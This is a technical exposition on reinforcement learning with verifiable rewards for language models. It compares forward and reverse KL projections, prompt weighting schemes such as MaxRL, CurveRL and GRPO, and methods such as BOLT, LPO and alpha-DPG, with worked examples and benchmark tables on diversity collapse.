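The constant comes from the entropies of the targets. This is a forward KL, so $p^*$ itself can be the target, whereas the reverse KL would be infinite.

The formula also contains the factor $A(x)$, the prompt's pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes 90 times as many accepted responses as one with a pass rate of 0.01, so it gets 90 times the weight when all accepted responses are pooled. Keeping the same number of accepted responses for every prompt removes the factor, but requires far more sampling on the hard prompts.

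Shu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose responses come from any sampler $q$ and each gets a nonnegative weight $w(x,y)$ in the loss. Training then fits the distribution proportional to $q\,w$ in forward KL, and each prompt counts in proportion to its average weight. Multiplying all the weights for a prompt by a constant leaves its target unchanged but scales how much the prompt counts by that constant. With base-model samples and weights $e^{r/\beta}$, for example, the target is the tilted distribution and the prompt counts in proportion to $Z_\beta(x)$. At $\beta=0.1$, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 counts about 50 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.01, nearly the same imbalance as pooling.

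### What a projection onto a network's policies lacks

The projection of a point onto a plane is the closest point on the plane. Both results above describe projections in this sense, because the goal of training is to find the member of the policy family closest to a set of targets. But projection onto a plane also has properties that depend on the plane being flat, and these may not hold for a network's policy family, which usually isn't flat.

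The relevant property is convexity. A set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, where a mixture tosses a coin (possibly a biased one) and then follows one policy or the other. On a convex set, at most one policy minimizes the reverse KL to a target $t$. If $q^\star$ is that policy and $q$ is any other member, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^\star)+\mathrm{KL}(q^\star\,\|\,t).$$

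The inequality holds because a small step from $q^\star$ toward $q$ stays in the set, so it cannot lower the divergence. This means that $\sum_y\big(q(y)-q^\star(y)\big)\log\frac{q^\star(y)}{t(y)}\ge 0$, and rearranging gives the inequality. It resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths, and the equality case is called the Pythagorean identity. The earlier relation $\mathrm{KL}(q\|a)=\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)-\log A$ is an instance of this identity, because the policies that always pass form a convex set and $-\log A=\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|a)$.

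The inequality implies that a policy whose divergence from the target is close to the minimum is also close to the projection. For example, if the divergence is within 0.01 of the minimum, the policy is within 0.01 of the projection.

Networks generally lack both properties, because a mixture of two policies that a network can represent may not be one it can represent. For example, a network might have one weight $\theta$ and be trained on two equally frequent prompts, each with two possible responses. The log-odds of the first response are $\theta$ on one prompt and $\theta^2$ on the other, and its target probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The reverse KL, added over both prompts, has two equally good minima, at $\theta\approx1.26$ and $\theta\approx-1.26$. Both give the first response a probability of 0.83 on the second prompt, but on the first prompt one gives it 0.78 and the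 other 0.22. An even mixture of the two would match the first prompt's target exactly and cut the total divergence from 0.19 to 0.02, but no value of $\theta$ produces it. The inequality also fails, because the two policies are different but equally far from the target.

The forward KL also has two minima in this example. It has its own Pythagorean identity for families whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from normalization, but a network with trainable inner layers doesn't have that form either. Two training runs can therefore reach the same score with different policies, and a policy can score close to the best possible without being close to the best policy. The identity for $J(\theta)$ still holds, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the family.

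### Two prompts and one parameter

A smaller example isolates the conflict between prompts. A model answers "1" with probability $p$ and "2" otherwise, using the same $p$ on prompts A and B. The verifier accepts only "1" on A and only "2" on B. The family of policies obtained by varying $p$ is convex, so every projection below is unique.

Suppose the policy answers "1" with the same probability $p$ on prompts A and B, and "2" otherwise. The base model has $p=0.5$, and A makes up 60% of the prompts and B 40%. The success-conditioned distributions always answer "1" on A and "2" on B. The average forward KL is therefore $-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=0.6$. Training on the pooled accepted responses also gives $p=0.6$ here, because the base pass rate is 0.5 on both prompts.

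For the reverse KL, the penalized objective is

$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)-\beta\Big[p\log\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}\Big].$$

Its derivative is $0.2-\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the optimum has log-odds of $0.2/\beta$.

| Policy | $p$ | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forward KL | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
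| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.02$ | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.60 |

We can use the $\beta=0.1$ row to check the identity. With a separate probability for each prompt, the objective could reach 0.931. The best shared $p$ reaches 0.543, and its average reverse KL from the tilted targets is 3.87. The shortfall of about 0.387 is 0.1 times that divergence.

The two directions give different answers because they average different quantities. When prompts share one probability, minimizing the forward KL sets it to the weighted average of the target probabilities, here $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$. Minimizing the reverse KL instead sets its log-odds to the weighted average of the targets' log-odds. With a base of 0.5, the tilted targets have log-odds of $1/\beta$ on A and $-1/\beta$ on B, so their weighted average is $0.2/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. Minimizing the forward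 KL to the tilted targets at $\beta=0.1$ still gives $p=0.6$ to four decimal places, so the difference does not come from replacing $p^*$ with the tilted distribution.

Under the reverse KL, a prompt with only a modest majority of the weight can determine the shared policy almost entirely. At $\beta=0.02$, the model raises its average pass rate by ten points while its pass rate on prompt B falls almost to zero. The reverse KL can also cause a related collapse within a single prompt, onto a few accepted answers, which the next section examines.

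If the base model instead has $p=0.9$ and the prompts are equally frequent, the base pass rates are 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. A thousand samples for each prompt yield about 900 accepted answers of "1" and 100 of "2", so a model trained on the pool stays at $p=0.9$. Giving each prompt equal weight moves it to 0.5. The average pass rate is 0.5 for any $p$, so it is the same for a model that succeeds half the time on both prompts as for one that succeeds only 10% of the time on B.

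Repeating the procedure compounds the effect of pooling. In the earlier 60–40 mix with a base of 0.5, if each round samples from the latest model and trains on the pooled successes, it multiplies the odds of "1" by $0.6/0.4=1.5$. The probability $p$ then rises to 0.6 after one round, 0.69 after two, and more than 0.98 after ten. Although each round is a forward projection, the sequence approaches the same extreme as the reverse KL with a vanishing penalty. If each round instead weighted the prompts by frequency alone, $p$ would stay at 0.6 after the first round.

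### How much each prompt counts

The same weights appear in reinforcement learning without any explicit target. Let $\mu_\theta(x)$ be the current policy's pass rate. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mu_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mu_\theta(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{accepted}\big].$$

The last expectation is the direction a model moves when it imitates its own accepted responses. Maximizing the average pass rate multiplies that direction by $\mu_\theta(x)$, just as pooling does, so prompts the model rarely solves have little effect on the update.

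Dividing $\nabla\mu$ by the pass rate $\mu$ removes the factor and gives the gradient of $\log\mu$. For this reason, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which maximizes the average log pass rate. In practice, MaxRL divides the summed gradients of the successful responses in a group by the number of successes, whereas the usual estimator divides by the size of the whole group. It also subtracts a term that reduces noise.

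They relate this objective to pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses passes. Since pass@$k$ is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, its gradient is $k(1-\mu)^{k-1}\nabla\mu$. Adding these gradients for every $k$, each divided by $k$, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-\mu)^{k-1}\,\nabla\mu=\frac{\nabla\mu}{\mu}.$$

The log pass rate therefore combines pass@$k$ for all $k$, and ordinary reward maximization keeps only the first term. With $N$ responses per prompt, Tajwar and colleagues prove that their estimator equals, on average, the gradient of the first $N$ terms. Together, these terms give the prompt a weight of $\big(1-(1-\mu)^N\big)/\mu$, which is at most $N$. At a pass rate of 0.001, 16 responses give a weight of about 16, while the full objective would give 1,000. The weight is this much smaller because a group of 16 rarely contains a success.

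For a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation in GRPO's formula is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Mroueh works out that accepted responses get a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$ and rejected ones get $-\sqrt{\mu/(1-\mu)}$. Rare successes and rare failures therefore get the largest factors in magnitude. Together the two factors give $\nabla\mu/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt\mu$.

The table lists these weights on $\nabla\mu$ at three pass rates. Its last column gives the best $p$ in the two-prompt example with the 60–40 mix and no KL penalty.

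| Objective | Weight on $\nabla\mu$ | $\mu=0.01$ | $\mu=0.5$ | $\mu=0.99$ | Best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Log pass rate | $1/\mu$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.6 |
| Pass@8 | $8(1-\mu)^7$ | 7.5 | 0.06 | about 0 | 0.51 |

GRPO drives the pass rate on prompt B to zero, just as plain reward maximization does. The pass rates on A and B are $p$ and $1-p$, which have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it cannot change the relative weight of the two prompts. Maximizing the log pass rate gives the same solution as minimizing the forward KL with prompts weighted by frequency. Maximizing pass@8 splits probability almost evenly between the two prompts' answers, because eight tries then nearly always include a success on each prompt. The pass@8 gradient can also conflict with the pass@1 gradient, as a later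 section explains.

With a KL penalty, scaling a prompt's whole objective changes only how much the prompt counts. GRPO scales only the reward, which changes the prompt's target. The effective $\beta$ becomes $\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the pass rate of the policy that generated the responses. The effective $\beta$ is half the nominal value at a pass rate of 0.5 and about a tenth of it at 0.01 or 0.99. A GRPO round with a KL penalty is thus a reverse-KL projection in which prompts keep their ordinary weights but have targets of different sharpness.

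Tajwar and colleagues first tested their objective, MaxRL, on image classification, where maximizing the log pass rate is the same as minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss and the gradient can be computed exactly. Plain reward maximization made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 sampled labels per image, while MaxRL came close to exact cross-entropy training as the number of samples grew. They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes, where MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat a standard reward-maximizing method with 128.

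The results on language models point the same way, but not at every stage of training. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs, GRPO peaked at around epoch 10. MaxRL was slower but overtook GRPO at around epoch 30, and its pass@$k$ fell much less. On two Qwen3 base models and four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL improved pass@$k$ over both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight cases.

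*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that no weight, including $1/\mu$, is best for every purpose, because each one expresses a preference about which improvements are worth most. It also objects to justifying $1/\mu$ by maximum likelihood, whose optimality in statistics assumes that the data come from a fixed population. Here they come from the policy being trained. This seems right, and the two-prompt example supports it, since 1, 0.6 and 0.51 are each the correct answer to a different question.

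CurveRL weights a prompt by $f(\mu)/F(\mu)$, where $F(\mu)$ is the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of at most $\mu$ and $f$ is its density. A prompt gets more weight if it ranks among the hardest and if many other prompts have similar pass rates. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula would reduce to MaxRL's $1/\mu$. CurveRL estimates $f$ and $F$ from the last ten batches, leaving out prompts on which all responses passed or all failed.

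Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt, and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

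The gains over MaxRL in pass@1 are too small to mean much, but those in pass@64 are 2.2 and 4.7 points. The table also supports MaxRL's advantage over GRPO in experiments by a different group. Since the methods differ only in their prompt weights, the choice of weights evidently affects real models, as expected if prompts compete for shared parameters. This doesn't prove that they compete, though, because training stops long before it reaches an optimum, and the weights also change which prompts improve first.

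### Making the projection explicit

In ordinary RLVR the targets never appear in the code. Two methods compute them and fit the network to them directly.

Shu and colleagues do this offline. Their method, BOLT, samples $N$ responses per prompt from the base model, scores them, and gives each a weight of $e^{r/\beta}/\hat Z(x)$, where $\hat Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the $N$ responses. It then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the weighted responses. Suppose two of eight responses pass and $e^{1/\beta}=9$. Then $\hat Z=(2\times9+6\times1)/8=3$, so each passing response gets a weight of 3 and each failing one a weight of 1/3. The passing responses get 6 of the 8 units of weight, which matches the tilted pass rate of 0.75 for a base pass rate of 0.25. Dividing by $\hat Z$ gives every prompt the same total weight.

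BOLT has the same targets as the penalized objective but fits them by minimizing forward KL. The two give the same policy when the network can match every target, a condition Shu and colleagues state. Otherwise they can differ widely. In the two-prompt example at $\beta=0.1$, BOLT would end at $p=0.6$ and the penalized objective at $p=0.88$.

They compared BOLT with GRPO and with Refit, a baseline that weights the same kind of samples by the raw reward, using Qwen3-8B:

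| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Training time (GSM8K / MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.7% | 55.8% | none |
| Refit | 89.2% | 58.4% | 7.0 / 14.3 hours |
| GRPO | 90.0% | 61.4% | 45.4 / 55.7 hours |
| BOLT | 90.7% | 62.0% | 6.8 / 13.8 hours |

These are single runs, so the small lead over GRPO may be due to chance. Much of the time saved comes from sampling and scoring the responses before optimization starts. Shu and colleagues attribute the lead over Refit to BOLT's correct target. But raw reward weights also make each prompt count in proportion to its pass rate, so the methods differ in both their targets and their prompt weights. At a small $\beta$ the targets would be nearly identical, and the prompt weights would account for most of the difference. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their runs don't vary the exponential weighting and the normalization separately.

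A fixed set of samples may also contain no successes for a hard prompt. With eight responses and a pass rate of 0.01, there is a 92% chance that none passes. All eight weights then equal 1, and the model imitates its own failures on that prompt. Extra epochs don't help, but sampling again from the improved model can. Resampling raised the best GSM8K score from 90.7% to 91.7% for Qwen3-8B, and the best score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 92.4% to 94.1% for Qwen3.5-9B.

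The other method works during reinforcement learning. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a distribution over the $K$ responses that GRPO samples for a prompt. Each response's share is proportional to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, so all the shares start at $1/K$. They prove that the first policy-gradient step on a group is exactly a gradient-descent step on the reverse KL from this distribution to a target proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is a response's reward. The temperature $\tau$ depends on the policy-gradient method's normalization. It is 1 with no normalization, the standard deviation of the rewards in GRPO, and their mean in MaxRL.

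If two of eight responses pass, the target gives those two a combined share of 0.48 without normalization, 0.77 under GRPO and 0.95 under MaxRL. Dividing by a smaller number therefore sharpens the target, whereas in the earlier description it increased the prompt's weight. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single small step. They differ over several steps on the same responses, because a policy gradient keeps moving in its original direction while a projection slows down as it nears the target.

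Listwise policy optimization (LPO) performs the projection explicitly, using either forward or reverse KL. With forward KL, the update changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its target share minus its current share, so the change is zero when the two are equal. The targets cover only the sampled responses and change with every batch, and the update averages over prompts that share the network's weights. LPO therefore makes a series of small projections toward changing targets rather than computing the overall projection onto the network's policy family.

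Qu and colleagues paired each version of LPO with a policy-gradient method at the same temperature, in 15 combinations covering logic puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry. Both versions had better pass@1 in 13 of the 15. The forward version had better pass@$k$ in all 15 and the reverse version in 11. The targets were the same within each pair, so these differences must come from how training approached the targets.

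Qu and colleagues also tried fitting the same targets by weighted likelihood, one response at a time, the form of loss that BOLT uses. On MATH, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this did much worse than either LPO or GRPO. At the start of each round, its gradient differs from that of forward LPO only by a term that averages to zero over many samples, and they attribute the worse performance to the noise this term adds. BOLT's success with such a loss suggests that the noise does less harm when training makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset, but nobody has compared the two settings directly.

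## How the choice of divergence shapes the compromise

In the two-prompt example, forward and reverse KL led to different policies because the prompts conflicted. They can also lead to different policies on a single prompt if the network can't give every accepted response its ideal probability. A forward-KL fit then covers the accepted responses but also produces many failures, while a reverse-KL fit passes more often but may repeat a few responses.

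### Why the reverse KL to the ideal is infinite

A language model gives every response a positive probability, because the softmax that turns its scores into next-token probabilities returns only positive numbers. Each rejected response, to which $p^*$ gives zero probability, therefore adds an infinite term, $\pi(y)\log(\pi(y)/0)$, to the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p^*)$. This divergence is infinite whether the policy fails half the time or once in a billion tries, so it can't be used to rank one setting of the weights above another.

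In the forward KL, the sum runs only over accepted responses, and the policy gives all of those a positive probability. On accepted responses $\pi(y)=\mu\,\pi^+(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi)=-\log\mu+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi^+).$$

The first term is the charge for failures and the second the charge for wrong proportions among the accepted responses.

RLVR with a KL penalty avoids the infinity by aiming at the tilted distribution instead. The same kind of split gives

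$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\|\mathrm{Bern}(\mu_\beta)\big)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|p^*)+(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|a^-).$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the first term grows roughly like $(1-\mu)/\beta$, while the penalty for wrong proportions stays the same. At $\beta=0.01$, each percentage point of failures adds about 1 to the first term, whereas the first percentage point adds 0.01 to the forward KL.

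### When pass rate outweighs closeness to the base model

Dymetman builds his explanation of collapse on this imbalance. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_\beta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|p_\beta)=\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|a)\big]-\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi'}}{\beta}.$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $\beta$, so any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs it as $\beta$ falls. He compares two policies for the five-response prompt from the first section. One follows $p^*$ 93% of the time and fails otherwise. The other passes 98% of the time but gives the third response a probability of 0.88. Their total variation distances from $p^*$ (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) are 0.07 and 0.54. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores better once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064.

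At such a small $\beta$, $p^*$ would beat both, but Dymetman argues that a network usually cannot reach $p^*$, though it can reach narrow policies. A network only has to learn one token at each position to memorize one accepted response, but to match $p^*$ it needs the right probabilities at every point where accepted responses diverge. The reachable policies with the highest pass rates therefore tend to be narrow, and a smaller $\beta$ moves the optimum toward them.

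He calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. The prediction fails if the network can express a broad policy with a pass rate near 1, because among policies with equal pass rates, the objective is highest for the one closest to the base model.

Suppose a model solves a problem by either of two methods, uses each half the time, and passes 90% of the time with the first and 80% with the second. Training can change how often it uses each method, but can't make either more reliable. Under $p^*$, the first method accounts for $0.45/0.85$, or 53%, of responses. The forward-KL fit matches that share and passes 85% of the time. The reverse-KL fit at $\beta=0.01$ multiplies the odds of the first method by $e^{0.1/0.01}$, about 22,000, so it almost never uses the second method and passes about 90% of the time.

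### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough to compute everything exactly. Each response is three tokens long and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible responses. The verifier accepts the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The base model's probabilities for each token depend on all earlier tokens. These probabilities were drawn at random and are only mildly uneven, and the model passes about 35% of the time.

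The trained policy is a bigram model with 21 adjustable scores. Its third token depends only on the second, so it can't carry the first token forward to the third position. Since the verifier requires exactly that, the family doesn't contain $p^*$. Dymetman maximized the penalized objective by gradient ascent at a range of $\beta$ values:

| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
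| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Here it ranges from zero, for a single sequence, to 3.30, for an even spread over all 27 sequences. The named sequences all pass, so the pass rate is at least 97% at $\beta=0.2$ and above 99% at the smaller values of $\beta$.

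He also searched the same family for the policies closest to $p^*$ in forward KL and in total variation. The base model's distances in the next table follow from its pass rate.

| Policy | Pass rate | Total variation from $p^*$ | Forward KL from $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Best forward-KL fit | 0.39 | not listed | 1.02 |
| Best total-variation fit | at least 0.63 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
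| Reverse KL, small $\beta$ | about 1 | 0.67 | 6.3 |

The forward-KL fit is wrong 61% of the time. It copies how often each third token follows each second token under $p^*$. Its choice of third token doesn't depend on the first, so it does only slightly better than random guessing, which would match one time in three. Failures account for $-\log 0.39\approx0.94$ of its 1.02 divergence, so the proportions among its accepted sequences are nearly right. The fit is still barely closer to $p^*$ than the untrained base model is.

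The reverse-KL policy almost never fails, but it has lost nearly all the variety. Its total variation distance from $p^*$ is about the same as the base model's. The distance dips at intermediate values of $\beta$, between about 0.2 and 0.5, because moving probability off rejected sequences at first reduces it more than concentrating probability on a few accepted ones increases it. The forward KL rises throughout.

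Which error is worse depends on how people use the model. If they can run the verifier on its output, they can discard the forward-KL fit's failed responses. This takes about 2.6 draws per accepted sequence and gives a distribution within about 0.08 of $p^*$ in forward KL. Filtering doesn't change the narrow policy's distribution, because its responses already pass. If users see a single unchecked response, the narrow policy is much better.

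The pattern held for eight random base models. At $\beta=0.02$, the average pass rate was 0.996 and the average total variation distance from $p^*$ was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for the best total-variation fits.

### Collapse when the family contains the target

The restriction to bigram policies explains only part of the collapse, the drop from nine sequences to three. A bigram policy that always passes can use at most three sequences, one for each middle token, because the middle token must determine the third token and the first token must match the third.

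The drop from three sequences to one is avoidable. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together hold about 51% of the probability under $p^*$, and 000 alone holds about 33%. A policy that keeps all three in their original proportions is therefore closer to the base model than one that produces only 000, with a KL divergence smaller by $\log(0.51/0.33)\approx0.44$. Both policies always pass, so the three-sequence policy scores higher at every positive $\beta$. Gradient ascent did not find it, so this second stage is an optimization gap.

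Dymetman found the same problem in an unrestricted family, where the third token could depend on both earlier tokens. This family contained $p^*$, yet exact gradient training still collapsed at small $\beta$. His explanation is that the steep gain in pass rate early in training pulls the policy toward a narrow solution before it can get near $p^*$. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse.

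Raising the pass rate $\mu$ can narrow a policy. If every response has its own logit, the derivative of $\mu$ with respect to an accepted response's logit is $\pi(y)(1-\mu)$, so the logits of more common accepted responses rise faster. In the five-response example, the second response's logit initially rises 2.2 times as fast as the first's, and the odds between them move away from the base model's. The KL penalty pulls the odds back, but its strength is proportional to $\beta$.

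*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Without a KL penalty, this leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For a 0/1 reward, the target is then uniform over accepted outcomes, which differs from $p^*$. Small groups of samples can also cause collapse, as the section on interactions between prompts explains.

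### Divergences between forward and reverse KL

The α-divergences fill in the range between the two directions. For $0<\alpha<1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi,p^*)=\frac{1-\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,p^*(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

As $\alpha$ tends to 0 this becomes the forward KL, and as $\alpha$ tends to 1 it becomes the reverse KL. Rejected responses contribute nothing to the sum, so the divergence is finite for every $\alpha$ below 1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that it splits into a charge for failures and a charge for wrong proportions:

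$$D_\alpha(\pi,p^*)=\frac{1-\mu^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+\mu^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi^+,p^*).$$

For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the first term is 0.11 in the forward-KL limit, 0.21 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 10 at $\alpha=0.99$. They illustrate the effect with three responses and the target $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$:

| Policy | Pass rate | Forward KL ($\alpha\to0$) | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.9$ | $\alpha=0.99$ |
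|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 0.90 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

The even policy is closest to the target by forward KL but farthest at $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.99$, the two narrow policies are almost tied, even though one of them gives almost no probability to an accepted response.

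### Training with α-divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues turned this family into a training method called α-DPG (the letters stand for distributional policy gradient). One step works as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each of 128 problems from the current policy, and run the verifier on them.
2. Estimate the base model's pass rate $A(x)$ on each problem by averaging $a(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)/\pi(y\mid x)$ over the four responses. The division corrects for sampling from the current policy instead of the base model. Raise any estimate below 0.0001 to that value.
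3. Compute the ratio $\rho=p^*(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ for each response, using $p^*=a\,r/A$. It is zero for rejected responses.
4. Replace the verifier's reward with $\rho^{\,1-\alpha}-1$, capped at 10.
5. Subtract the average of the other three responses' rewards, and take an ordinary policy-gradient step.

Suppose one accepted response has a quarter of its ideal probability and another has four times its ideal probability. At $\alpha=0$ their rewards are 3 and −0.75, at $\alpha=0.5$ they are 1 and −0.5, and at $\alpha=0.999$ both are almost 0. A rejected response always gets −1. A low $\alpha$ therefore corrects the proportions among accepted responses, while an $\alpha$ near 1 treats them all alike, as plain reward maximization does.

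The cap limits the very large ratios that rare accepted responses can have. Without it, training was unstable at $\alpha$ of about 0.5 or less. Estimating $A(x)$ from 128 base-model samples instead of four samples from the current policy did not clearly help.

Changing $\alpha$ also changes how much each problem counts. If the accepted responses already have the right proportions, the gradient for a problem before capping is $\mu^{\alpha-1}\nabla\mu$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the gradient of the pass rate. At $\alpha=0$ it is the gradient of the log pass rate, which gives hard problems far more weight. At a pass rate of 0.01, $\alpha=0.25$ would give a weight $\mu^{\alpha-1}$ of about 32, which the cap reduces to 11.

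### Results on theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematical proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They used about 10,000 solvable problems, held out 200 for testing, and trained for 200 steps, roughly three passes over the data. On each test problem they generated 256 proofs, and they measured precision by pass@1 and coverage by pass@256.

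The GRPO baseline has no KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One variant adds a strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$), and another gives a bonus to less probable correct proofs. RLOO and ReMax are other policy-gradient methods, and pass@$k$ training optimizes pass@$k$ directly.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Pass@$k$ training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
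| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0$ | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.75$ | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.995$ | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

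Raising $\alpha$ increases precision but reduces coverage, as the theory predicts. This tradeoff is much milder than in the bigram experiment. The forward-KL version gains 6.5 points of precision over the base model without losing coverage. GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty does almost as well as $\alpha=0.25$ on both measures, so a large $\beta$ can also preserve coverage.

The entropy of the proof commands followed the same trend, at 2.81 for the base model, 2.65 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 1.64 for GRPO. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model produced 16 identical proofs.

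The test set has 200 problems, so the two-point lead in coverage of $\alpha=0.25$ over the base model is four problems. The broad trend across many values of $\alpha$ is more convincing than any single comparison. But pass@256 depends heavily on hard problems, and a low $\alpha$ gives those more weight, so some of the coverage may come from the changed weighting of problems rather than from better proportions among each problem's proofs. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and it covers one base model and one task.

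It also doesn't show whether changing $\alpha$ changes the optimum or only the path training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low $\alpha$ and raising it gradually, but leave this to future work. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained at a high $\alpha$ throughout, that would show that the path matters.

### Changing the penalty instead of the target

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also names reverse KL as a primary cause of lost diversity, but changes a different part of training. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. The prompts it nearly always solves (at least six of eight for Llama, seven for Qwen) go into one group and the rest into another. On the harder prompts, the model then learns to maximize reward with no KL penalty. On the easier prompts, the training objective has no reward term,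 only a divergence that keeps the model close to its original answers.

One version uses forward KL, which amounts to rehearsing stored responses. The stored responses are all correct, so the target is in effect $p^*$, which differs little from the base model on prompts the base model nearly always solves. The other version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from each of the two distributions to their even mixture. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$.

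They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries for the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on another SQL benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics. In the table below, "Single" means one response generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the mathematics column averages pass@$k$ scores over six benchmarks.

| Method | Bird, single | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
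|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

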